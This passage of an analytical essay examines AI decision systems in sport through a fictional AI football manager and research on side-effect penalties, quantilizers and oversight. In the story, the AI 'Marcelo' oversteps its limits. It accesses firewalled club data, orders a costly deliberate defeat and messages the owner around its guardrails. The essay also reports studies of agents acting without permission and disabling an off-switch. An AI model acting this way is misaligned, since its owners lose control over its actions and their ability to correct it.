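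In Norway, a 71 per cent majority in an open vote to keep VAR didn't settle whether the decision was legitimate, as it usually would, because the two sides disagree about whose decision it is. Most of the clubs that play under VAR don't want it, while most of the delegates who voted to keep it came from clubs that never use it. In Brann's *Går sammen i nytt initiativ mot VAR*, the club's chairman acknowledges the clear majority for keeping VAR, but a resolution of Brann's own members binds him to oppose it. Some opponents also object on practical grounds. Rosenborg's chairman says the club isn't against technology in principle, but that VAR "simply does not work well enough".

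English supporters have much less power. In 2024, Premier League clubs voted 19 to 1 to keep VAR because it makes decisions more accurate, according to *Premier League clubs vote in favour of keeping VAR* (Ewing, 2024). Two years later, the Football Supporters' Association surveyed nearly 8,000 Premier League fans. *Premier League fans back call to scrap VAR* (Report, 2026) reports that 76 per cent did not support VAR and 97 per cent thought it had made football less enjoyable. More than 70 per cent also disagreed that it had made refereeing more accurate, so we can't tell from the survey whether fans objected to the procedure or doubted the decisions. People who dislike VAR may also have been more likely to respond.

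Just over half of these supporters go to more than 15 home games a season (a club plays 19 in the league). They reject VAR but still go, probably because there is no other club they want to watch. So an arrangement can last for years without being accepted if the people who reject it have neither a vote nor a good alternative. The first premise is true of Sweden and partly true of Norway, but Premier League football has not unravelled.

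### Wimbledon without line judges

Wimbledon let players challenge line calls from 2007 to 2024, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). In 2025 it replaced the line judges with an electronic system that calls every ball, and it ended challenges because the cameras used to review them would now make the original call.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game on Centre Court when Sonay Kartal hit a ball long and the electronic line-calling system failed to call it out. BBC's *'Human error'* explains that operators had mistakenly switched off the system on one side of the court for a whole game, and it missed three calls. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, had made two of them himself without knowing why the system hadn't. This time he stopped play, made a phone call and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, though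 Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

The rules required the umpire to make the call if the system failed, and to replay the point only if he couldn't tell where the ball had landed. Pavlyuchenkova said he admitted afterwards that he had seen it land out. If so, she, the umpire and probably much of the crowd knew the right call, but she had no way to use that knowledge. This supports Trivedi and colleagues' point about procedures that let people contribute what they know. It doesn't support their stronger claim, because the decision was wrong and an appeal would have helped by correcting it.

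Wimbledon responded by stopping operators from switching off the ball tracking, according to Sky Sports. That prevents the same mistake but gives players no new way to object, such as the video reviews Pavlyuchenkova had asked for.

Even before the failure, Emma Raducanu had called some of the system's decisions "dodgy", and Belinda Bencic thought it was inaccurate at this tournament. Iga Świątek had doubts but said she "has to trust" it, which is closer to compliance than acceptance. Yet the club's chair, Debbie Jevans, said it had brought in the system because "the players wanted it". Players may have wanted the technology in general but distrusted this installation of it. Apart from any question of accuracy, Karen Khachanov missed the line judges because he found the courts too big and lonely without them (RNZ, 2025).

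### Challenges or full automation?

Major League Baseball tried both arrangements in the minor leagues before choosing challenges. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) quotes the league's conclusion that the tests "revealed a clear preference among fans, players, managers, and other personnel" for challenges. This is the league's own summary and includes no percentages, but it covers people who had experienced both arrangements.

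The preference is hard to justify on accuracy alone, because full automation would also correct the many mistakes that nobody challenges. It fits the view of Trivedi and colleagues that systems should defer to people's judgement, but a simpler explanation is that challenges are fun. At a Cincinnati Reds game in the first week of the season, the television commentator said that two successful challenges in a row had drawn louder cheers than the team's two home runs.

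Experiments outside sport also suggest that people want some say in decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people to predict students' test scores and let them use either their own predictions or a statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they had to use its numbers unchanged, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust each number by up to 10 points. In another of their experiments, nearly as many chose the model when the limit was 2 points. However, the participants were choosing a tool, so the results may not apply to people who have a decision made against them.

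*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered legal proceedings less fair with an AI judge than with a human one. The gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. This supports Trivedi and colleagues, but participants seemed to worry mainly that an AI would be less accurate and less thorough, and less that the parties wouldn't get to voice their opinions. People who came to believe that an AI judge was accurate might therefore accept it more readily than the argument about due process implies.

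English football is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. Goal-line technology uses cameras to decide whether the whole ball has crossed the line, and tells the referee within about a second. Players can't appeal. In 2026, clubs in the Championship rejected a cheaper form of video review that would have given each team two requests per match, according to Pulse Ghana's *English clubs reject the use of VAR in the Championship next season*. They cited the cost and the disruption for spectators. But Sport.ro's *Prima țară europeană majoră care respinge arbitrajul video în fotbal* reports that they kept goal-line technology, which supporters and officials regard as useful and unobtrusive.

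| System | Can a team or player challenge a ruling? | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-line technology in the Championship | No | Clubs kept it |
| Video review proposed for the Championship | Yes, twice per match | Clubs rejected it |
| VAR in the Premier League | No | Clubs kept it, but most supporters surveyed opposed it |
| Electronic line calls at Wimbledon in 2025 | No | Players were divided |
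| Baseball's strike-zone challenges | Yes, until a team loses two | People who tried it preferred it to full automation |

Whether people accept a system seems to depend at least as much on its speed and the kind of question it decides as on the right to challenge its rulings. Whether a ball crossed the line has a definite answer, but a video referee may spend minutes judging whether a defender's arm was in a natural position. Human referees also fail the test as Trivedi and colleagues state it, since footballers have never had a right to appeal against most refereeing decisions during a match.

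These cases are consistent with a weaker version of the argument, that people may not need to contest every ruling if they had a say in adopting the system and can still get rid of it. Championship clubs have that power over goal-line technology, and Swedish supporters have it over VAR. Job applicants have no such power over an employer's screening software, so the right to contest an individual rejection matters more to them.

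Even the weaker version applies better to officials than to competitors. Opponents have no right to be consulted about a rival's tactics, and owners usually appoint human managers without asking anyone. Opponents' complaint against G2OAT has to be about how it treats them and the game, and Suits and MacIntyre are more useful on that question than a theory of due process.

### Do people get used to it?

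Much of the resistance could be unfamiliarity. Football's rule-makers rejected goal-line technology in March 2010. That June, at the World Cup, a shot by England's Frank Lampard landed well behind Germany's goal line, and the officials missed it. The rule-makers approved the technology two years later, and it is now among the least controversial parts of the sport.

Tennis players also took time to accept electronic calls. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Roger Federer was so annoyed by a successful challenge that he asked the umpire to turn the system off. By 2025 every event on the men's ATP Tour used fully automated calls, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025), although the French Open still had line judges. This history suggests that baseball's preference for challenges may not last. Defector points out that once people agree that a machine can correct human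 mistakes, they may wonder why they should wait for a human to make one first.

VAR hasn't gained acceptance in this way. The Premier League introduced it in 2019, and most of the supporters in the 2026 survey still wanted it removed. In Norway, the same number of top clubs opposed it in late 2026 as in early 2025. Familiarity seems to make people more accepting of a system that quickly settles a question of fact, but it hasn't done so for VAR, which interrupts celebrations to reconsider a judgement.

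Defenders of machines can also say that critics idealize the human officiating that came before. Crowds have always abused referees, and an official who makes an obvious mistake that no one can correct does not have much legitimacy either. Public correction may even improve an official's reputation. In Triple-A baseball in 2025, about half of the calls that players challenged were right, so spectators could see that the players were wrong about as often as the umpire. Wimbledon gave up this advantage when it removed challenges, because players could no longer demand proof.

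Later acceptance of a change is still ambiguous evidence that it was good. Trivedi and colleagues note that systems can shape what people want, so satisfying those wants doesn't show that the system served people well. Some people who disliked the change may also have stopped watching, and new spectators have nothing to compare it with. A child who starts going to tennis now probably won't find a court without line judges lonely, but Khachanov might still be right that the sport lost something when they left.

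## Repairing the goal, and what the repairs cause

In the second half of Martinez's story, Wickersham's executives try to give G2OAT's successor, an AI manager called Marcelo, everything that the old goal left out. They teach it about fair play, the club's history and church origins, and the philosophy of its namesake, the former Leeds manager Marcelo Bielsa. It has to win promotion, but not at the expense of the club's values.

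Under Marcelo, Wickersham play more fairly but draw matches that G2OAT would have won, and fall from first place to sixth. The staff prepared the system in a couple of weeks and were slow to install guardrails. For a while it explores the club's finances, marketing and branding, which a firewall normally separates from the football data. Frederick thinks this is harmless, perhaps even healthy.

The team recovers to finish fourth and reaches the play-off final at Wembley, where the winner is promoted to the Premier League. With two minutes of normal time left, Wickersham make it 2–2 while an opponent lies on the ground after a collision, and the referee allows the goal. Marcelo then orders the players to let West Bromwich Albion walk the ball into the net, and Wickersham lose 3–2. Economists in the story value promotion at about £500 million. Wickersham had perhaps an even chance of winning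 if the match went to extra time, so the order cost them about £250 million on average.

Before the final whistle, Marcelo has prepared publicity in 20 languages about the conceded goal for influencers. It also sends a marketing plan to Olivia Madison's phone, bypassing the staff it normally works through. The club becomes famous around the world, and companies compete to sponsor it.

### Leeds v Aston Villa, April 2019

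Marcelo's order copies one that Bielsa really gave in April 2019, in a match that the story dates to 2020. The BBC reports that Leeds played on while the Aston Villa striker Jonathan Kodjia was on the ground. Tyler Roberts of Leeds seemed about to put the ball out of play, as players customarily do for an injured opponent, but instead passed to Mateusz Klich, who scored. After a brawl, Bielsa told his team to let Villa equalise.

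Villa had good reason to feel cheated. In Sky Sports' *Leeds 1-1 Aston Villa*, their manager, Dean Smith, says his players had just put the ball out for an injured Leeds player. He says he suggested the free goal and Leeds agreed after talking it over. In *Marcelo Bielsa FIFA Fair Play Award acceptance letter*, Bielsa adds that fitness coach Benoit Delaval significantly influenced the decision. At Wembley, by contrast, Pedro only passes on an order.

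The real gesture also sacrificed little, since Leeds gave up only a remote chance of automatic promotion. After the draw, Sheffield United had 88 points, five more than Leeds, with one match left, according to ThePapare's *Sheffield United promoted to Premier League after Leeds draw with Villa* (2019). A win would have left Leeds three points behind, and beIN SPORTS's *Chaos in Leeds as Villa is gifted a point* notes that Sheffield United had a far better goal difference. Leeds also still had over 20 minutes to score again, against ten men.

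FIFA (2019) made the sacrifice sound much larger when it gave Bielsa and the team its Fair Play Award. It wrote that the draw let Sheffield United secure promotion "at Leeds' expense" and that the stakes made the act more remarkable. An AI that learned about the match from this statement would overestimate how much Bielsa was willing to lose.

### Three explanations for Marcelo's order

Olukotun writes that with the intentional loss, "the AI's alignment is complete". The club's instructions partly support this view, since a commitment to sportsmanship means little if it disappears when money is at stake. But Olukotun's evidence is that the public loved the loss, and Marcelo's own campaign helped produce that reaction. The sporting director, who had proposed teaching the system those values, objects that this is not what the club had in mind.

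Marcelo may instead have overlearned a single example. Martinez hints at this by writing that Marcelo had learned Bielsa's lessons "all too well". Wembley and the 2019 match both involved an opponent on the ground and a disputed goal, but at Wembley far more was at stake and the unfairness was less clear. Bielsa's full record is also more mixed than one famous goal suggests. Sports Mole's *Leeds and Marcelo Bielsa collect FIFA Fair Play award* recalls that he paid a £200,000 fine for the club over "Spygate", in which Leeds had sent someone to watch a rival team's training.

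The third possibility is that Marcelo was pursuing a goal nobody had set, such as making the club famous. Some evidence supports this, though less strongly than it first appears to. Marcelo had studied the club's marketing, and its publicity was ready suspiciously early, but an AI could have produced it in the few minutes between the conceded goal and the whistle. Marcelo had also left the team's leading scorer, Bryce Adams, out of the starting line-up, but his teenage replacement scored both Wickersham goals, and Adams gave away a penalty after coming on by the 80th minute. Frederick had also told his executives to "change the narrative, though not the results". If they passed that instruction on to Marcelo, the goal of fame came partly from Frederick.

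The system's records could help settle the question. If a marketing plan from the week before the final already relied on a deliberate defeat, that would be strong evidence of a goal nobody set. The club could also restart Marcelo from a copy saved just before the order, change one detail, and see whether it still gave the order.

| Change to the situation | If it is aligned | If it overlearned the 2019 match | If it wants publicity |
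|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the ground will ever see the match | Concedes | Concedes | Plays on |
| The opponent is clearly faking the injury | Plays on | Concedes | Concedes if the story would still spread |
| Wickersham benefit from a different injustice, such as a wrongly awarded penalty | Finds a way to give the advantage back | Takes the penalty | Does whatever would attract more attention |

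The answers might be mixed, because a system can give weight to both fairness and publicity. A capable system might also detect that it was being tested.

Whatever its motive, Marcelo went beyond its remit, and real systems do this too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the model to reply to a customer, and the model might also comment on a linked internal ticket. The models changed something without permission in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of those that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

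*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a completed task that also causes unintended harm, and warns that the success may stop users from noticing the harm. Something similar happens at Wickersham, where, once the campaign has worked, nobody seems to ask how Marcelo got Madison's number.

### Adding values to the goal

When a goal leaves something out, the obvious remedy is to add values to it, and at Wickersham this mostly works. The team becomes the least penalised in the division, and sponsors stop complaining. The team also wins less often, which the club had agreed to accept.

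It is hard to decide how much each value should count. "Not at the expense of our values" sounds like an absolute limit, under which no sum of money could justify keeping an unfair goal. If the club wanted a compromise, somebody had to say whether one fair act was worth £250 million, and nobody did. Bielsa's letter distinguishes what is legal from what is fair. But a written list of values doesn't supply the reflexes, shaped by education and examples, that the letter says people rely on when there is no time to reflect.

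Rivals can also exploit a value once they know about it. If Wickersham give back any goal they score while an opponent is down, opponents have a reason to fake injuries. In the story, supporters argue for years about whether the West Bromwich player waited a second or two before grabbing his head. Trivedi and colleagues warn that even a system with the right values can do harm once others respond to it.

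### Updating the goal at intervals

An owner who can't write a complete goal might still notice what is going wrong and correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting the owner inspect the state of the world at regular intervals, then either give the system a new goal or switch it off.

Periodic inspections don't rule out a loss without further assumptions. Between two inspections, a system might destroy a great deal of community for a tiny gain in results, so the only sure way to prevent a loss would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore build on their result for small changes, in which the goal includes the attributes currently most worth improving and the system reduces others only to improve those. They also assume that each further increase in an attribute adds no more value than the last and takes at least as many resources.

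That result holds only near the starting point, so the system must work slowly enough that the principal can update the goal before the state leaves this safe region. Each update is then guaranteed to bring an improvement, until improving the most valuable attribute left out of the goal is worth as much as improving those included in it.

The guarantee becomes much stronger if the system can also hold everything outside its current goal fixed. The principal then names only two attributes at a time, the one where extra resources do the most good and the one where they do the least. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state. The football club with four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100, reaches that state in three updates.

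| Goal names | Results | Style | Sportsmanship | Community | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| Results and community | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| Results and style | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| Sportsmanship and community | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

The owner has to know how each attribute is doing and which one matters most at the moment, and has to update the goal before the damage is hard to undo. Frederick let G2OAT pursue the same goal for nearly two years, by which time much of the country hated the club. His update was so rushed that the guardrails came late. At Wembley, Marcelo gave its order and the players carried it out before anyone could have changed its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume in their model that the system doesn't hinder people from updating it, but their method doesn't ensure this.

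### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also penalise side effects in general, without listing them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a penalty is better than a ban. A ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot from breaking a vase in its path, but it would also stop the robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable penalty, the robot would still make the omelette, because the reward for cooking outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs. It would walk around the vase, because saving a few seconds does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

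The penalty has to compare the world with some baseline, and a bad choice creates new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one simulation, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks. A football AI with this second kind of penalty might win promotion and then get the club relegated.

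Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their penalty is the average loss in how easily the robot can reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this into "attainable utility preservation". Their system earns

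$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Each $Q_i$ measures how well the system could still achieve another goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The other goals can be random, because an action that leaves random goals achievable will probably leave the designer's true goal achievable too. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with many goals that involve vases.

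Suppose there are two such goals, and the system could score 10 on each if it did nothing. A shortcut through the vase earns 1.0 but lowers one of these scores to 4, while a detour earns 0.9 and lowers one of them to 9.8. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the shortcut is worth $1.0 - 0.67 \times 6/20$, or 0.80, and the detour is worth about 0.89, so the system takes the detour even though no one told it to avoid the vase.

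In small simulated worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. But the simplest version still disabled its own off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the consequences came later. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the system never finished its task, because finishing ended the simulation and made every other goal unachievable.

Later tests gave mixed results. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single random goal prevented many side effects in much larger simulated worlds, with a modest loss of performance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewarded a system for staying able to do other tasks later, and showed that the basic version of this reward brings back the sushi problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted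 the penalty to language-model agents and kept violations close to a rate the operator chose.

The method suits a robot in a room better than a football manager, because it could discourage promotion but allow the manager to soak part of the pitch with the sprinklers at half-time. Turner and colleagues' formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so that a system would have no reason to avoid being switched off. Promotion brings in so much money that it would change the club's ability to do almost anything, while soaking part of the pitch changes very little that lasts.

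### Limiting how hard the system optimises

A system that searches less hard for the highest score is less likely to find the options where the score is most misleading. Jessica Taylor at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, proposed one such system, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer takes a base distribution, such as the actions a human might choose, ranks those actions by score, and picks at random from the top few per cent.

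If it picks from the top fraction $q$, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Therefore

$$\text{expected harm from the quantilizer} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from the base distribution}.$$

Suppose human managers choose equally often among 100 match plans, which score from 1 to 100. The plan that scores 100 is an ugly trick that does 200 points' worth of harm not counted in its score.

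| The system picks at random from | Average score | Average harm | Score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 plans, as people do | 50.5 | 2 | 48.5 |
| The best 50 | 75.5 | 4 | 71.5 |
| The best 20 | 90.5 | 10 | 80.5 |
| The best 5 | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Only the best plan | 100 | 200 | −100 |

Picking from the best 20 gives the best balance here, but an owner who didn't know about the harm couldn't work that out. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty about choosing an acceptable level of risk. Human managers also waste time and order fouls, so a quantilizer that uses their behavior as its base distribution will sometimes do so too. It will also never use a brilliant plan that no human would try, and such plans are much of the reason for having a superhuman manager.

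MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In the example, a system that picks from the best 20 plans has a 5 per cent chance of using the trick in any one match, which gives it a 91 per cent chance of using it at least once in a 46-match season. A human manager's chance over the same season is 37 per cent.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a system playing pinball could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that imitated the best human attempts did better than a full optimiser on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of all the human attempts only on a task with a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory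 gave a guarantee.

*Correlated Proxies* compared ways to limit optimisation by keeping a system close to a base policy, testing them in five environments. Penalising unusual situations worked better than penalising unusual actions, because small changes in a medicine's dose, for instance, can add up to very abnormal blood glucose.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer way of selecting among 75 candidate actions for a robot, in which the top-scoring action was not always chosen. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of its tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain, and no setting was best for every kind of error. These results fit the earlier theorem that some limited optimisation is beneficial, but finding the right amount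 still takes trial and error.

### Partial delegation with appeal

People can keep some decisions, or let the AI decide and allow others to appeal. Either approach helps most when staff or the public would otherwise have no say. Baseball's challenge system works well because a machine can settle a disputed call within seconds and the teams accept its ruling.

At Wembley, nobody could have settled so quickly whether giving the goal back was right. Even in 2019, when people had talked it over, the Leeds defender Pontus Jansson tried to stop Villa from scoring, and Sky Sports reports that his team-mates told him off. Bielsa acknowledges that the players found the instruction extremely uncomfortable to follow.

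A club would do better to decide in advance which orders need a person's approval. It would be sensible to include orders to concede a goal deliberately, drop a player for objecting, or contact the press. Approving these orders takes little time because they are rare. The safeguard fails when the approver has stopped paying attention, or when the harm comes from many ordinary orders, such as telling each player to commit one foul.

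Telling the system to ask first also isn't enough. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were told to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of ambiguous cases. Technical limits on what a system can open or send are more dependable. Wickersham's limits seem to have had a gap, since Marcelo could still message Madison after the guardrails were in place.

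### Trials against opponents who adapt

Testing an AI on old matches can't show how opponents will respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues propose "dynamic evaluation", in which the other parties in the test adapt to the system. A club could put its AI into a simulated league, let rival programs train against it between matches, and measure how well it does afterwards. Such a trial might have shown that opponents could gain an advantage by faking injuries against Marcelo.

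Trivedi and colleagues set several requirements for a useful trial:

- The opponents have to respond strategically, in ways that resemble real behaviour.
- The designers have to decide how many rounds of "I think that you think" to simulate.
- They also have to say what kind of stable outcome the score is supposed to measure.
- Scores have to be comparable between systems and between groups of opponents.

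They conclude that no existing method meets all the requirements together. Many tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, use opponents that follow a script.

When this approach was used against Go programs, adaptive opponents found a weakness that years of ordinary play had missed, but each repair left the program open to a new attack. Football would be even harder, because the simulation would need believable referees, sponsors and crowds. A club could get some of the benefit more cheaply by paying a few experienced coaches to spend a month trying to beat the system.

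### Changing the institution's rules

Some problems can't be fixed by one principal acting alone. A club that gives up an ugly tactic loses matches to clubs that keep using it, but a league can stop every club from using it, as Major League Baseball did with slow play in 2023. Trivedi and colleagues argue that designers should treat institutions as part of the system, because cooperation lasts when the rules make it worthwhile for each participant.

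If a system treats penalties as prices, the league has to set them high enough to deter it. A £10,000 fine for coming out late after half-time won't deter a club that is chasing £100 million, but losing a point might. Tougher penalties burden every club, including those that did nothing wrong. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI in days, while laws and customs take months or years to catch up. A new rule may also create a new gap, as the third point for a win did.

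Rules about sportsmanship are especially hard to write. Badminton requires players to use their best efforts to win, which let its federation disqualify four pairs for losing on purpose. Read literally, a similar rule in football would punish Bielsa's team for the act that won it an award. At Wembley, better enforcement would have been simpler. Referees are supposed to stop play for a possible head injury, and if the referee had done so, there would have been no goal to give back.

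### Matching remedies to failures

Remedies work best when people can see and describe the harm. They work worst when software keeps prices high without any agreement, when staff have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right, and when a system has acquired a goal nobody set.

| Failure mode | Most useful remedy | Is it a good one? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal leaves something out | Update the goal often, and hold everything else steady in between | Yes, if the owner notices the harm in time and the system works slowly enough |
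| The measure stops tracking the goal | Limit how hard the system optimises | Partly. It reduces the harm but gives up some of the benefit |
| Legal tactics break norms | Change the rules, and require approval for unusual orders | Partly. It works for tactics that somebody has already thought of |
| The people judged learn to game the system | Run trials with people who adapt, then reward what only real effort improves | Partly. Some signals, such as cover letters, may not recover |
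| Rivals find a weakness | Run trials against opponents who adapt | Partly. The trials find some weaknesses but can't show that none remain |
| Rivals copy a harmful tactic | Make one rule for everyone | Yes, if the tactic is easy to define |
| Pricing software keeps prices high without an agreement | Test how the software responds to a competitor's price cut | No. A test can reveal the behaviour, but it is hard to write a law against it |
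| Staff stop checking, lose skills or leave | Keep some decisions for people, and have them practise without the system | No, once the system is right so often that checking rarely pays |
| The public rejects the system | Give those affected a say in adopting it and the power to remove it | Yes for officials, but rivals have no such claim over a competitor |
| A repaired system pursues a goal nobody set | Restrict what it can reach, and test saved copies | No. Restrictions limit what it can do but don't change what it is trying to do |
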